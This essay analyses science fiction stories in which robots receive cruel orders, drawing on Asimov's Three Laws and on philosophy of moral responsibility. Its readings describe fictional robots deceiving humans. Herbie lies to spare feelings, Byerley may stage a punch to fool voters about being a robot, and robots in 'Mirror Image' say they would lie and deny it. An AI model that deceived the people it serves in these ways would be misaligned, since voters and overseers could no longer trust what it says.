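# Robots Ordered to Act Cruelly Toward Humans in Science Fiction, and What the Stories Show About Machine Ethics

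## The kind of story, and the ideas needed to read it

A number of science fiction stories center on a machine built to obey and a human who orders it to injure, frighten or humiliate somebody, or to pretend to do so. This report calls such an instruction a cruel order. In Isaac Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", for instance, a human orders a robot to frighten two men.

These works include magazine stories from the 1940s, a Disney animation, television episodes and recent novels. They are not a recognised subgenre, and most have little in common apart from the situation. Grouping them is still useful because a cruel order takes a deed that usually belongs to one party and splits it between two. The human wants the victim hurt, but the machine does the hurting, perhaps without understanding it or being able to refuse, so it is no longer obvious whom to blame.

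The obedient robot was something of a novelty. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) traces the word "robot" to the Czech *robota*, forced work, which the playwright Karel Čapek took up for his 1921 play *R.U.R.* Čapek's manufactured workers rebel and wipe out humanity. Creations that destroy their creators soon became a stock plot, and Asimov, who was 20 when he began writing robot stories in 1940, was tired of it. He wanted robots that engineers had designed with safeguards, like any other product. Once those safeguards include obedience, the person giving the orders matters at least as much to the story as the robot does, unlike in stories where a robot attacks people of its own accord.

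### The Three Laws

Asimov worked out his safeguards with the editor John W. Campbell, and all three appeared together for the first time in the story "Runaround" (1942). In paraphrase:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, nor let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

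The laws are listed in order of priority. If a man tells his robot to break a neighbour's arm, the robot refuses, because the First Law forbids the injury and outranks the Second Law, which requires obedience. If he tells it to take itself to pieces, it complies, because only the Third Law forbids that, and the Third ranks below the Second. Clarke concludes that nobody can use a robot as a tool or accomplice in battery or murder, or even in self-mutilation or suicide.

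In "Runaround" itself, the ranking of the Laws fails to settle what the robot should do. Speedy, a robot on Mercury, has orders to fetch selenium for two human explorers, but a toxic gas near the selenium threatens to destroy it. According to an article in The Conversation for the story's seventy-fifth anniversary, Speedy retreats from the gas, feels bound by the order again once it is safe, and goes back, so it ends up running in circles. The explorers break the loop by putting themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law and overrides everything else. Under a strict ranking the loop would never have started, because an order outranks self-protection. Evidently the two lower Laws can balance each other, and only the First reliably overrides the rest.

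If robots followed the Laws literally, most stories about cruel orders would be very short, because the robot would refuse. Writers get their plots from ambiguities in the wording, and Clarke collects several. One is the word "harm". A mind-reading robot in an early Asimov story decides that hurt feelings count as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. If fear counts too, a robot cannot obey an order to terrify someone, even if it never touches him. The word "human" is just as ambiguous, because whoever builds the robot decides which creatures it will recognise as human. A robot may also have to weigh one harm against another. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie knocks the breath out of a little girl while snatching her from the path of a tractor, having judged the small injury better than the large one.

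The case in Clarke's collection most relevant to cruel orders is a kind of blackmail. A man orders a robot to hurt someone and threatens to kill himself unless it obeys. The robot must either injure a human being or risk letting one die. Both halves of the First Law apply, and its text does not rank one above the other.

The Laws also apply only to robots, a limit that no redefinition of "harm" would remove. The Conversation uses the example of military drones, where the human controller may be responsible for a killing but cannot break Asimov's Laws. Someone who gives a robot a cruel order therefore breaks none of the three Laws, and a reader has to use ordinary morality to blame him.

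### Agents, patients and sentience

The obedient machine tends to blur two roles in ordinary morality, the moral agent and the moral patient. *Moral agents* (Haksar, 1998) describes moral agents as those who are accountable for at least some of what they do, and are therefore open to praise and blame. A moral patient, which Haksar calls a "recipient", is a being to whom others owe consideration for its own sake, so it can be wronged and not just damaged, as a chair can.

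Healthy adults fill both roles, so everyday talk seldom separates them. Animals show that a being can fill one role without the other. On a utilitarian view, a cat has a claim on people because it has feelings, yet nobody thinks it has done wrong by scratching. According to Haksar, Kantians hold that only persons can fill either role. They still condemn cruelty to animals because it may indirectly harm persons. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, and it is one possible reason to object to cruelty towards the machines in *Westworld* and "Punishment Without Crime".

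Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness, which covers any experience with an inner feel, including neutral ones like seeing a square. Many philosophers think sentience, or consciousness more broadly, is what makes something a moral patient.

A machine that suffered but could not weigh reasons would be like the cat, a patient but not an agent. It is harder to accept that something could be an agent but not a patient. Haksar thought this was impossible, unless one used "agent" in a weak sense that included robots and corporations. Semler argues that it is possible even in the full sense. She says a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and she argues that none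 of these requires inner feeling. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything in particular, and people apply the concept of pain to others whose pain they do not feel. For understanding, the hardest of the four, she imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. It injures someone, explains correctly why that was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. She says it is not clear why its lack of feeling should free it from responsibility.

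Carissa Véliz, whom Semler answers at length, thinks it should. For Véliz, an agent has to feel the pull of moral reasons, and a being with no idea what pain is like cannot do that. She allows that an agent needs only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain. Semler doubts that so little experience could be enough, because ordinary sadness does not teach anyone what depression is like. Her reply has force but does not settle the question, since all the people in her examples do feel things, and she concedes that her claim is partly speculative because no unfeeling moral agent exists to examine. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that most philosophers deny that current computers are agents in any sense that would make them responsible.

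A reader of fiction can leave that dispute open. An author can give a robot excellent moral reasoning but no feelings, or the reverse, and the reader then has to judge what the robot has done separately from what people have done to it.

It helps to keep three facts about any such story apart:

- **Whether the injury is real or pretended.** This concerns the person on the receiving end. A blow that never lands can still cause real fear, so "pretended" does not settle whether anyone suffered.
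- **Whether the machine knows what it is doing.** This bears on whether the machine is to blame. Criminal lawyers speak of an innocent agent, a person who carries out someone else's crime without the knowledge or capacity needed for guilt, and some of the robots in Asimov's *The Naked Sun* are in much that position.
- **Whether the machine can feel anything.** This bears on what people owe to it, and leaves open what it owes to them.

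Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A robot might know that it is bluffing and feel nothing about it. Another might do terrible damage without knowing it and be horrified afterwards.

### What responsibility requires

A person can cause something without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. She caused the explosion, but if she had no reason to expect it, it is doubtful that she deserves blame. Philosophers usually group the other requirements for responsibility into two conditions, which the same encyclopedia's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as a control condition and a knowledge condition. The agent must have had enough freedom in acting, and must have been in a position to know what she was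 doing.

Intention also matters, though it affects how much blame is due more than whether any is due, since people blame carelessness too. P. F. Strawson, in a 1962 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the source of much later work, observed that people resent an injury done out of malice quite differently from the same injury done by accident. They react to the attitude behind the act. When a robot carries out a cruel order, the malice, if there is any, may belong entirely to the person who gave it.

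Of the conditions for moral responsibility, control is the difficult one for an obedient machine to meet. On a common view, an agent has the necessary control only if she could have done otherwise. Clarke notes that the Laws are built into the circuitry of Asimov's robots' brains, so that a robot should never even think of breaking them. When the First Law does not forbid an order, such a robot has no alternative to obeying, and on this view it is not responsible for what follows.

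In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the view that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to do something that another man, Black, wants done. Black can interfere with Jones's thinking and will do so if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides in favour by himself, so Black does not interfere. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted for his own reasons. Critics reply that Black needs some way to foresee the decision. If Black can foresee it because determinism is true, those who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If the decision is not determined, Jones may have had an alternative after all.

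The example also applies to robots. If a robot was glad to carry out a cruel order, Frankfurt's reasoning would count against it, even if its obedience circuit would have forced it to obey anyway. A reluctant robot that acted only because the circuit forced it would have an excuse.

Yet a machine's gladness to obey may be no more its own than its obedience. Moritz Schlick wrote in 1930 that a man is unfree when someone forces him at gunpoint to do what he otherwise would not do. This describes a hostage, but it is hard to apply to a robot whose makers gave it the wish to obey, because there may be nothing else the robot would otherwise do. Brainwashed people raise the same difficulty, since they act as they choose, yet it is doubtful that they are responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that programming undermines the autonomy that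 responsibility needs, and that a robot therefore cannot be a moral agent.

If the robot is not to blame, the human who gave the order is the natural one to hold responsible. He knew what he was asking for, wanted it, and could have chosen not to ask. Blame is harder to assign when the order was vague or the machine carried it out in a way no one foresaw. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap. The less people can control or predict what a machine does, the less fair it seems to blame them for it. A cruel order narrows the gap because at least one person asked for something bad, but it does not always close it, since the machine may do something very different from what he asked.

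### What fiction can count as evidence for

Clarke reads Asimov's robot stories as a thought experiment in design, a way to work out what follows from a set of rules before anyone builds the machine. One fictional case in which every robot obeys the Laws and a person still gets hurt is enough to prove that the Laws have a gap. The case of the blackmailer who threatens suicide likewise proves that two requirements of the First Law can conflict.

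The number of stories in which the Laws go wrong does not show how often such rules would fail in practice, because Asimov needed gaps in the Laws for his plots. In a remark that Clarke quotes, Asimov said that the Laws had "just enough ambiguity" to keep supplying conflicts, and that he could always find a new angle in their 61 words.

Philosophers disagree about whether a story's characters, atmosphere and incidental detail help or hinder moral judgement. De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, think they help. Their example is an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which the leaders of a fleet destroy a liner because they suspect that the enemy is tracking it, although its 1,345 passengers may still be aboard. The decision saves 47,973 people. In a classroom puzzle, one would compare the numbers and think no further about it,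 whereas viewers of the episode see how hard the choice is and watch the president keep the ship's name on her desk.

Borstner and Todorović (2025), in *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details*, count such details as contamination. In experiments, people judge the same conduct more harshly when the victim is identifiable, and their judgements about sacrificing people vary with those people's ethnicity. Even professional philosophers answer differently when the order of the cases changes. A story has far more of these influences than a bare puzzle. Borstner and Todorović accept that a reader may find a thought experiment inside a story, but want the reader to take it out and test it separately.

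Their advice seems right for finding gaps in rules, since the blackmail case still works with no characters in it. It is less convincing when the question is what somebody meant or understood. Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, points out that literature can give access to a character's mind that no real case offers. An author can tell the reader that the robot did not know the gun was loaded, while with an actual machine that might be the point in dispute.

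The same freedom makes stories poor evidence of how machines or people behave. Fisher thinks fiction can sometimes establish that a thing happens in the world, but only when real conditions constrain what the author invents. *To Kill a Mockingbird* can illustrate how prejudice makes people disbelieve a witness because its invented trial reflects race relations that really existed. A story about a cruel order might meet that test in its portrait of the bully who gives the order, but not in its account of Asimov's robot brains, which nobody has built. Fisher also discusses Katherine Furman's warning about the ticking-bomb case, in which torturing a suspect is the only way to save a crowd. Torture gets the truth in that example because the philosopher who wrote it decided it would, whereas actual victims often say anything to make the pain stop. An author likewise decides whether a fictional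 robot obeys perfectly or refuses at the last minute.

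## "The Bicentennial Man": a robot told to frighten two men

Asimov's *The Bicentennial Man* (1976) follows a household robot called Andrew over two hundred years. Andrew belongs to Gerald Martin, shows a gift for carving wood, and earns enough from it to buy his freedom. A court allows this, but the Three Laws are still built into his brain, so he must obey any human who gives him an order. He moves into a small house of his own and, after Martin's death, begins to wear clothes. One day he sets out alone for the town library and gets lost.

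### The orders

Two men of about twenty come across a field towards Andrew, and he asks them the way. They realise that he must be the free robot they have heard about. The taller one finds his clothes disgusting and tells him to take them off. Andrew hesitates. Nobody has spoken to him in that tone for so long that his Second Law circuits jam for a moment. The man repeats the order and Andrew undresses. The First Law does not apply because no human is at risk, so the Second Law requires him to obey.

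The man then tells Andrew to stand on his head. Andrew starts to object that his head is not meant for that, but the man tells him to try anyway. Andrew tries and falls heavily. The Third Law gives him a reason to refuse, since a fall might damage him, but the Second Law outranks it. He stays on the ground for the same reason when the man tells him to lie there.

Andrew's freedom makes his position worse. One of the men says that a robot without an owner could be theirs as much as anyone's, and the other says that nobody can object because they are not damaging property. If Andrew still had an owner, the men would at least have to worry about paying for him.

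They discuss taking him apart. Andrew cannot stop them, because he would have to obey a firm enough order not to resist, and because a struggle might hurt them, which the First Law forbids. The second man suggests ordering Andrew to take himself apart, saying it would be fun to watch him try. His friend likes the idea but wants to get Andrew off the road first. Then George Martin, Gerald's grandson, runs up.

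So nobody ever gives the order to dismantle, though summaries often say someone does. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson uses the scene to argue that the Laws are a poor basis for machine ethics, and she writes that the bullies gave the order. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* makes the same mistake. Their criticism of the Laws still holds, because Andrew would have had to obey. But both accounts also leave out that George gets rid of the men by giving a cruel order of his own.

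Andrew sees George coming and wants to signal to him, but has been ordered to lie still. George tells him to stand up, and he does. The Second Law does not rank one person's orders above another's. Earlier in the story, one of Martin's daughters persuades Andrew to play with her by pointing out that her father only *hoped* he would do the cleaning, whereas she is ordering him to play. If Andrew obeys the more forceful order, George could not have safely relied on telling him to walk home, because the two men could have shouted at Andrew to stop.

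George is also far too old to fight them. When the tall man asks whether he means to attack, George says he does not have to. He explains that the robot has been with his family for over seventy-five years and values them above anyone else. He says he will tell it that the two men plan to kill him and ask it to defend him, and that it will choose him over them. The men begin to back away. George then says the men are about to harm him and orders Andrew, "Move toward them!" Andrew moves, and the men run.

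Andrew says afterwards that he could not have hurt the men, because he could see they were not attacking. George answers that he only ordered Andrew to move, not to attack, and that the men's "own fears did the rest."

### Why the bluff did not become an attack

George says his life is in danger and orders Andrew to move towards the men. Andrew does not believe that George is in danger, so the First Law does not require him to rescue anybody. The Second Law still obliges him to obey the order, which is only to walk a few steps. If the men had stood their ground, he would presumably have walked up to them and stopped.

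Asimov does not say what would have happened if Andrew had believed George, so we can only infer it from the Laws. The First Law would have required Andrew to act even without an order, and walking towards the men would not have been enough. Since the same Law forbids injuring them, he would first have looked for a harmless way to protect George, such as standing between him and the men or carrying him away. If he saw none, he would have had to choose between hurting the men and letting George die.

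Other stories give mixed guidance on how a robot makes that choice. In "Evidence", from Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the robot psychologist Susan Calvin imagines a robot that finds a madman about to set fire to a house with people inside. She says that it would do its best not to kill him, and that if it had to, it might easily go mad afterwards from having broken the First Law in order to keep it. But that robot would be saving several people, whereas George is one man facing two. Clarke quotes passages in which robots decide by counting lives, and another in which harm done by acting generally outweighs harm done by standing by. Both principles would have favored the two men over George. Clarke also quotes a robot that assures a human it must put his safety before anyone else's, which is roughly what George says Andrew will do.

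George's threat was therefore plausible, but he could not have known what Andrew would do if convinced. Andrew might have pinned the men down, injured them badly or frozen.

If Andrew had believed that George was about to die, George also could not have called him off. Once the men have gone, George tells Andrew to relax, and he does. But that is only an order, and the First Law overrides orders. Andrew would have ignored it until something convinced him that the danger was over.

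The bluff was safe only because Andrew looked at the scene for himself and did not take George's word for it. It is unclear whether George was counting on that. He announces in front of Andrew that he is *going to tell* the robot about a murder plot. An attentive listener would gather that the story was for show, and perhaps George meant Andrew to hear. But Andrew mentions only what he saw, and if one of the men had picked up a stone at the wrong moment, Andrew might have seen something that seemed to confirm George's story.

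A bluff that uses a robot can have a stronger safeguard. According to the wiki TV Tropes, the robot Daneel in Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* holds off a crowd of rioters with a blaster that can never be loaded. The gun would have been harmless whatever Daneel believed about the rioters.

### Whether fear is harm

Nobody touches the two men, but they are scared enough to run. If fear counts as harm, Andrew injured two human beings by walking towards them, and the First Law should have stopped him. He seems not to have expected them to be afraid. Afterwards he asks how anyone can fear robots, and George calls it a disease of mankind that nobody has cured yet.

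A robot that knew more about people would not have had this excuse. Herbie, the robot in "Liar!" (1941), which Asimov also included in *I, Robot*, can read minds because of a manufacturing fault, and he tells people what they want to hear. He falsely tells Calvin that Milton Ashe, a younger colleague she secretly loves, loves her too. He also falsely tells a mathematician, Peter Bogert, that the director, Alfred Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Calvin learns the truth when Ashe mentions that he is getting married, and Herbie, in a panic, tries to persuade her that she is dreaming. When Lanning and Bogert question him together, he cannot answer, because either answer would hurt one of them.

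Calvin works out why. The First Law forbids harm of any kind, and she asks the others whether hurt feelings, a deflated ego or lost hopes are not injuries too. Lanning starts to ask what a robot would know about such things, then remembers that this one reads minds.

His unfinished question explains the difference between the two robots. The same First Law governs both, but Herbie perceives every disappointment he might cause, while Andrew has to guess at feelings from faces and voices and is not very good at it. Clarke concludes that any robot that is given or develops an awareness of human feelings would have to take psychological harm into account. If so, the First Law has a serious weakness as a safety rule, because a manufacturer could produce a robot willing to terrify people simply by keeping it ignorant of fear.

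Treating every hurt feeling as an injury does not work well either. Herbie's kind lie hurts Calvin much more than the truth would have, and sometimes he has no harmless option. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in his assembly, but learning it from a machine would humiliate them, so he hurts them whether he tells them or keeps quiet. Calvin deliberately keeps repeating this dilemma to him until his mind breaks down.

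It seems more sensible to treat fear as a harm that varies in degree and let the robot weigh it against other harms, as Robbie did with the girl and the tractor. But this does not help Andrew, because the First Law protects only human beings. Unless the men also endangered George, their fright would count as harm and the destruction of a robot would not. If Andrew had understood fear, he would have had to refuse George's order and, if necessary, let the men take him apart. This too is an inference, but it requires only the ranking of the Laws and the assumption that fear is harm. A more precise definition of "harm" would not solve the problem as long as the First Law ignores harm to robots.

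Andrew later comes to understand such feelings. George's son Paul, also a lawyer, threatens the head of the company that makes the robots with an endless lawsuit unless it gives Andrew a humanlike body. He then asks Andrew whether he agrees. Andrew hesitates for a full minute. He knows that he is approving of lies, blackmail and the humiliation of a human being, but he tells himself that none of this is physical harm, and says yes. Years later, he puts similar pressure on the company's research director without help. Asimov writes that Andrew felt scarcely any First Law inhibition, because he had learned to reason that apparent cruelty might be kindness in the long run.

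On the road, Andrew could say that he had not known the men would be afraid. In the company's offices, he knows what Paul is doing to the man across the desk, and he avoids the First Law by deciding that only bodily injury counts as harm. Herbie, who could read minds, concluded that emotional injury counts too. Andrew's reasoning looks more like an excuse for getting what he wants than a discovery about what "harm" means.

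### If one of the men had fallen

Suppose one of the men had tripped as he ran and broken his wrist. Andrew's approach would have been part of the cause, but it would be hard to blame him, because he did not foresee that they would be afraid and the Second Law gave him no choice but to move. He would closely resemble the innocent agent of criminal law. The First Law would then have required him to go and help, and the injured man would probably have mistaken this for the attack George had promised.

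George could repeat, accurately, that he only ordered Andrew to move. But he had already told the men that the robot would attack them, and had then told Andrew, in their hearing, that they were about to harm George. Andrew's few steps were frightening because of what George had said first. A farmer who warns a trespasser that his dog is a killer, and then lets the dog trot over, cannot defend himself by saying that he only opened a gate. George frightened the men to make them run, so he cannot treat their fear as a side effect.

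George also suggests that the men's fear was irrational, a symptom of the general prejudice against robots. That prejudice is real in the story, but George had just given the men a good reason to be afraid. A minute earlier, they had been relying on the Laws to keep Andrew from resisting them. George then pointed out, correctly, that a robot has to act when it believes a human life is in danger, so anyone who believed him would have been sensible to run.

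George would therefore be responsible for the broken wrist, since he controlled his actions and could have foreseen that people fleeing in panic sometimes fall. But he might not deserve much blame, because he has a better defence than the one he gives. Andrew had bottle-fed him when he was a baby, and these men were about to destroy Andrew for fun. They smiled when George confronted them. He could not fight them, and they could have countermanded any order he gave to get Andrew away. Scaring them off was probably the mildest thing that would have worked.

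That defence assumes that Andrew is worth protecting for his own sake. If he is just an object that nobody owns, as the two men think, George put two people at risk to save an object. The defence also works only if the risk is small, such as a fall. If Andrew had believed the story about the murder plot and killed one of the men, George would have caused the death by lying to a powerful machine that was bound to act on what it believed, and it would hardly have mattered that he had only said "move".

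The legal position is less clear. When the court freed Andrew, it left Gerald Martin responsible for him. Martin is dead by the time of the attack, Asimov does not mention anyone taking over that responsibility, and George tells the two men that Andrew is no one's robot. An injured man would have had no owner to sue, but he could still have sued George for giving the order.

### A law against robot-harming orders

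George's mother, who is eighty-three, is furious when she hears what happened and tells him to fight for robot rights in the courts. George agrees at first mainly to calm her. Andrew suggests that judges and legislators will not do much for robots while people are afraid of them, so Paul takes on the court work and George starts giving speeches.

In one of them, to a convention of news editors, he argues that the Second Law gives every human a fearsome power over every robot, because anybody can order a robot to destroy itself for any reason or none. He asks whether people would treat an animal that way, and says that even an inanimate object that has served them well has some claim on them. A robot can reason and joke with people, he says, so people who can give it any order that harms no human should have the decency not to order it to harm a robot, unless human safety absolutely requires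 it. He adds that if robots have three laws to protect men, men could surely have one or two to protect robots.

The World Legislature eventually passes a law that forbids, under certain conditions, orders that would harm a robot. Asimov describes the law as endlessly qualified, with totally inadequate punishments, but says that it established the principle. Paul tells Andrew that it is unenforceable under most conditions, and worries whenever Andrew goes out in clothes. People continue to humiliate Andrew, and Paul explains that a vague offence is hard to prosecute when those who decide on guilt do not much disapprove of it. The law is more useful against a company with a reputation to lose, and Paul relies on it when he demands a new body for Andrew.

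The law also doesn't change the robots. The Second Law makes no exception for illegal orders, so Andrew would still have to undress on the road and hope that someone prosecuted the men afterwards. Changing the robots might have protected him better. Clarke reports that in the later novels, robots on worlds other than Earth have a stronger Third Law, so they would question an order to destroy themselves and obey it only for a truly legitimate reason. But a stronger Third Law might not have spared Andrew from undressing, since that did him no damage.

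George's own order would have been legal under the new law, because it harmed no robot. In his speech and on the road, he assumes that the First Law already protects human beings from anything a robot is ordered to do to them. Yet the First Law did not stop Andrew from frightening the two men, and Andrew had no idea that he was frightening.

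## "Evidence" and "Usher II": staged violence with a hidden victim

George scared two men by threatening an attack that Andrew was never going to make. In Asimov's "Evidence" (1946) and in "Usher II", a story in Ray Bradbury's *The Martian Chronicles* (1950), the violence does take place, but the people watching are wrong about who suffers it. The crowd in "Evidence" sees a politician knock down a man who may be a robot. The guests in "Usher II" think they are watching machines destroy robot copies of their friends, but the machines are killing the friends themselves.

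### The blow in "Evidence"

Stephen Byerley, a district attorney, is running for mayor. Francis Quinn, a politician who wants him to lose, claims that Byerley is a robot, because nobody has ever seen him eat or sleep. Quinn thinks a car accident disfigured and disabled the real Byerley, who then built a robot to live the public life he had lost. He thinks the real man now lives in the candidate's house, posing as his old teacher, John. Robots are illegal on inhabited worlds, so the charge would ruin Byerley if people believed it.

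Quinn takes his accusation that Byerley is a robot to Alfred Lanning and Susan Calvin at the company that makes all robot brains. Calvin hands Byerley an apple and he eats it, but she points out that anyone who could build such a convincing body would have thought of a stomach. Byerley refuses an X-ray on grounds of privacy. That leaves his behaviour, which Calvin explains could prove that he is human but not that he is a robot. A robot has to obey the Three Laws, so Byerley must be human if he breaks one, but if he keeps them he may be either a robot or a very good man.

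Byerley would prove little by disobeying a harmless order in public, since his maker could have told him beforehand to ignore it. The campaign therefore centers on the First Law, and the only convincing way for him to prove he is human is to hurt somebody.

Byerley gets his chance while speaking to fifty thousand hostile people. A thin man pushes to the front, and Byerley waves off a policeman and has the man brought up to him. The man shouts "Hit me!" and says that Byerley can't. He is ordering cruelty against himself, and he feels safe because he expects the First Law to stop Byerley from obeying. Byerley answers that he has no reason to hit him, then knocks him down. He apologises and tells his guards to take the man inside and make him comfortable. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and Byerley wins the election.

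Byerley later tells Calvin that his own staff had spread the rumour that he couldn't hit a man, and that some fool was almost bound to test it. Calvin has a different explanation. She says a robot may strike a human being in just one case: "When the human to be struck is merely another robot." John, she points out, spent the months before the election in the country and came back in time for the speech. If he had built one robot, she reasons, he could have built a second, simpler one.

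Asimov never confirms this, though he leaves clues. Lanning says a humanoid robot would take two months to make, and John has been away for two months when Quinn asks about him. When Byerley fetches John back, he asks whether John's part went well, and John says it went well enough. After the punch, Byerley's own people take the heckler away, and Asimov mentions no outside doctor. But John's "part" may only have been to keep out of Quinn's reach, and Byerley's account of the rumour explains the heckler just as well. Calvin is also biased, since she says she likes robots considerably better than people. Byerley eventually has himself atomised, so nobody can check.

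If the heckler is a robot, the blow does not prove that Byerley is human. Quinn's side has spent weeks trying to look inside Byerley's body, but nobody thinks to examine the heckler.

### Who dies in "Usher II"

"Usher II" first appeared as "Carnival of Madness" in the magazine *Thrilling Wonder Stories* in April 1950, according to BookBrainz. The government burned William Stendahl's fifty thousand books in a campaign against fantasy. On Mars, he spends four million dollars on a mechanical copy of Edgar Allan Poe's House of Usher and fills it with robots. His partner, Pikes, is a horror actor whose films the authorities also burned.

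The order of the deaths is easy to get wrong, because halfway through Bradbury changes what the first one was:

1. Garrett, an Investigator of Moral Climates, comes to condemn the house. Stendahl gives the word and a robot ape kills him. Pikes burns the body, and they send a robot Garrett back to his office to delay the demolition.
2. Stendahl gives a costume ball for about fifty-five members of the Society for the Prevention of Fantasy. During the party, Pikes finds half-melted cogs in the incinerator. The Garrett they killed was a robot that the real Garrett had sent in his place.
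3. The real Garrett arrives. He has already called the demolition crew, which is due in an hour.
4. An ape strangles Miss Blunt and stuffs her up a chimney. A pendulum kills Mr Steffens, robots bury Miss Drummond alive, and five more guests die. Miss Blunt, Mr Steffens and Miss Drummond all seem to be standing near Garrett, unhurt, discussing their own deaths.
5. Stendahl takes Garrett to the cellar, promising to show him his own double being killed. There is no double. He chains Garrett up, tells him that the dead were the real people and the survivors are the robots, and bricks him in. Then he and Pikes fly away as the house collapses, presumably on top of the remaining guests.

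Asimov came close to this plot himself in "The Tercentenary Incident" (1976). A president vanishes in a glitter of dust in a crowd and reappears soon after on a stage. A Secret Service agent concludes that someone has destroyed the president's robot double. Two years later, he suspects that the president died and that the double has been governing ever since. He thinks the robot accepted one man's death for the sake of three billion people. Calvin's example of the madman and the burning house rests on similar reasoning on a smaller scale, and it is hard to reconcile with her claim that there is "just one time" when a robot may strike a human.

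### Four combinations

What the onlookers believe about the victim can be right or wrong in two ways:

| | The victim is a human | The victim is a robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Onlookers believe it is a human** | Byerley's blow, if the heckler was a man | Byerley's blow, if Calvin is right; the ape's attack on the first Garrett |
| **Onlookers believe it is a robot** | The guests' deaths in "Usher II" | What Miss Pope and Garrett thought they were watching |

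If the heckler was a man, Byerley wronged him by injuring him to win votes, when the man had only shouted at him. The heckler did ask to be hit, but only because Byerley's staff had persuaded him that Byerley could never do it, and Asimov describes his face as blank with surprise. Consent obtained that way doesn't count for much. The voters, however, end up with a true belief about their candidate.

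When everyone knows the victim is a robot, no one is deceived and no human is hurt. If the robot cannot feel, the only remaining objection is that people are enjoying the appearance of suffering. The question of whether this hardens them comes up in *Westworld*.

The murders in "Usher II" depend on the lie that Miss Blunt is still alive. Miss Pope's alarm might have brought help for Miss Blunt or made the other guests flee. But once Miss Blunt appears to be alive and amused, nobody looks in the chimney and everyone stays in the house.

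The remaining combination, a robot that onlookers take for a human, covers two very different acts, though no human is hurt in either. If Calvin is right, Byerley knew he was hitting a machine. Stendahl thought he was having a man killed and the body burned, and only Garrett's caution prevented a murder. The table shows what happened to the victim and what onlookers believed, but the attacker's guilt also depends on what the attacker believed.

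### The fraud on the voters

If Calvin is right, the punch itself did about as much harm as a punch in a play. Actors can knock each other down without wronging anybody because the audience knows they are pretending. Byerley's audience thought the punch was real and decided an election based on it.

Byerley never explicitly says that he is human. He calls the charge ridiculous, claims a citizen's right to privacy, and tells Quinn that people have said he is a robot but have not proved it. He makes the false claim only through the punch. The punch is worse than his refusal of the X-ray because it makes voters think the question is settled. After the refusal, they knew it was still open and could vote against him for that reason.

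What Byerley did can be defended. Calvin calls the prejudice against robots unreasoning, and most people would forgive a candidate who hid his religion from bigots. She also thinks a robot would make the best possible official, since it could not be cruel, corrupt or tyrannical, and she says Byerley was a very good mayor.

Unlike a candidate's religion, the Second Law obliges a robot to take orders from strangers. Anyone who learned Byerley's secret, starting with John, might have been able to tell the mayor what to do. The First Law would stop the worst orders, but much city business harms nobody in any obvious way. Even an unprejudiced voter would have good reason to want to know this. Byerley's good record does not answer the complaint, because the voters never agreed to the risk.

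New Ohio Review's *Of the People, for the People, by the Robots* (2018) argues that robot rule weakens representative democracy because a robot in power can overrule its voters. The essay reads Asimov as still favouring robot leaders, because he trusts the Laws more than human morality. In "Evidence", Byerley doesn't need to overrule anybody, because he gets the voters' consent under false pretences. That is worse in one way, since people can often tell when a ruler ignores them and can object.

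The Three Laws don't forbid any of this. In "Mirror Image", a story in Asimov's *The Complete Robot* (1982), two mathematicians accuse each other of stealing an idea, and each man's robot supports its master's account. The detective Elijah Baley says that a robot ordinarily won't lie, but that it may lie to protect itself, is more likely to lie on a legitimate order, and is most likely to lie to keep a human from harm. One of the robots tells him that it would lie to protect its master's reputation and would then deny having lied. These robots are honest by default, but any of the Laws can override that.

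Byerley could appeal to several of these reasons. Clarke notes that the robot candidate must hide what it is because exposure would lose it the election and bring tighter controls on other robots. Calvin adds a First Law reason when she says that a robot mayor, though immortal, would step down after a decent term because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had ruled them. She counts the discovery as an injury, but not the deception. Herbie's lies in "Liar!" rested on much the same reasoning. A robot that recognises only felt hurt as harm has a reason never to confess, and that reason grows stronger the longer it lies.

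Deceiving people with pretended violence is not always so bad. George's lie misled two men who were about to destroy Andrew, and it was no longer needed once they ran. Byerley's lie misled a whole electorate about the question it was trying to decide, and he had himself atomised so that nobody could ever prove he had lied.

### What Stendahl's robots could have known

Bradbury describes most of the robots as fully grown but without memory, lying in packing cases until someone opens them on the evening of the party. He compares them to clocks and metronomes. If that is all they are, they understand nothing of what they do, like a mantrap. They differ in this from an innocent agent, who is a person and might have understood. The ape attacks the robot Garrett at a word from Stendahl and shows no sign of knowing or caring what it is attacking.

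The doubles are more puzzling. The robot Garrett seems to understand its mission, since it recites its orders back to Stendahl, including the report it must file to delay the demolition. Miss Blunt's double gives a sensible answer when Miss Pope protests that she has just seen her go up the chimney, so it must grasp that there are two Miss Blunts, but it need not know which one it is. If Pikes gave a machine with no past Miss Blunt's face and name, it might believe that it was Miss Blunt and that the thing in the chimney was the copy. Mr Steffens's double asks whether that is himself down in the pit and remarks how odd it is to see yourself die, which could be either a lie or a mistake.

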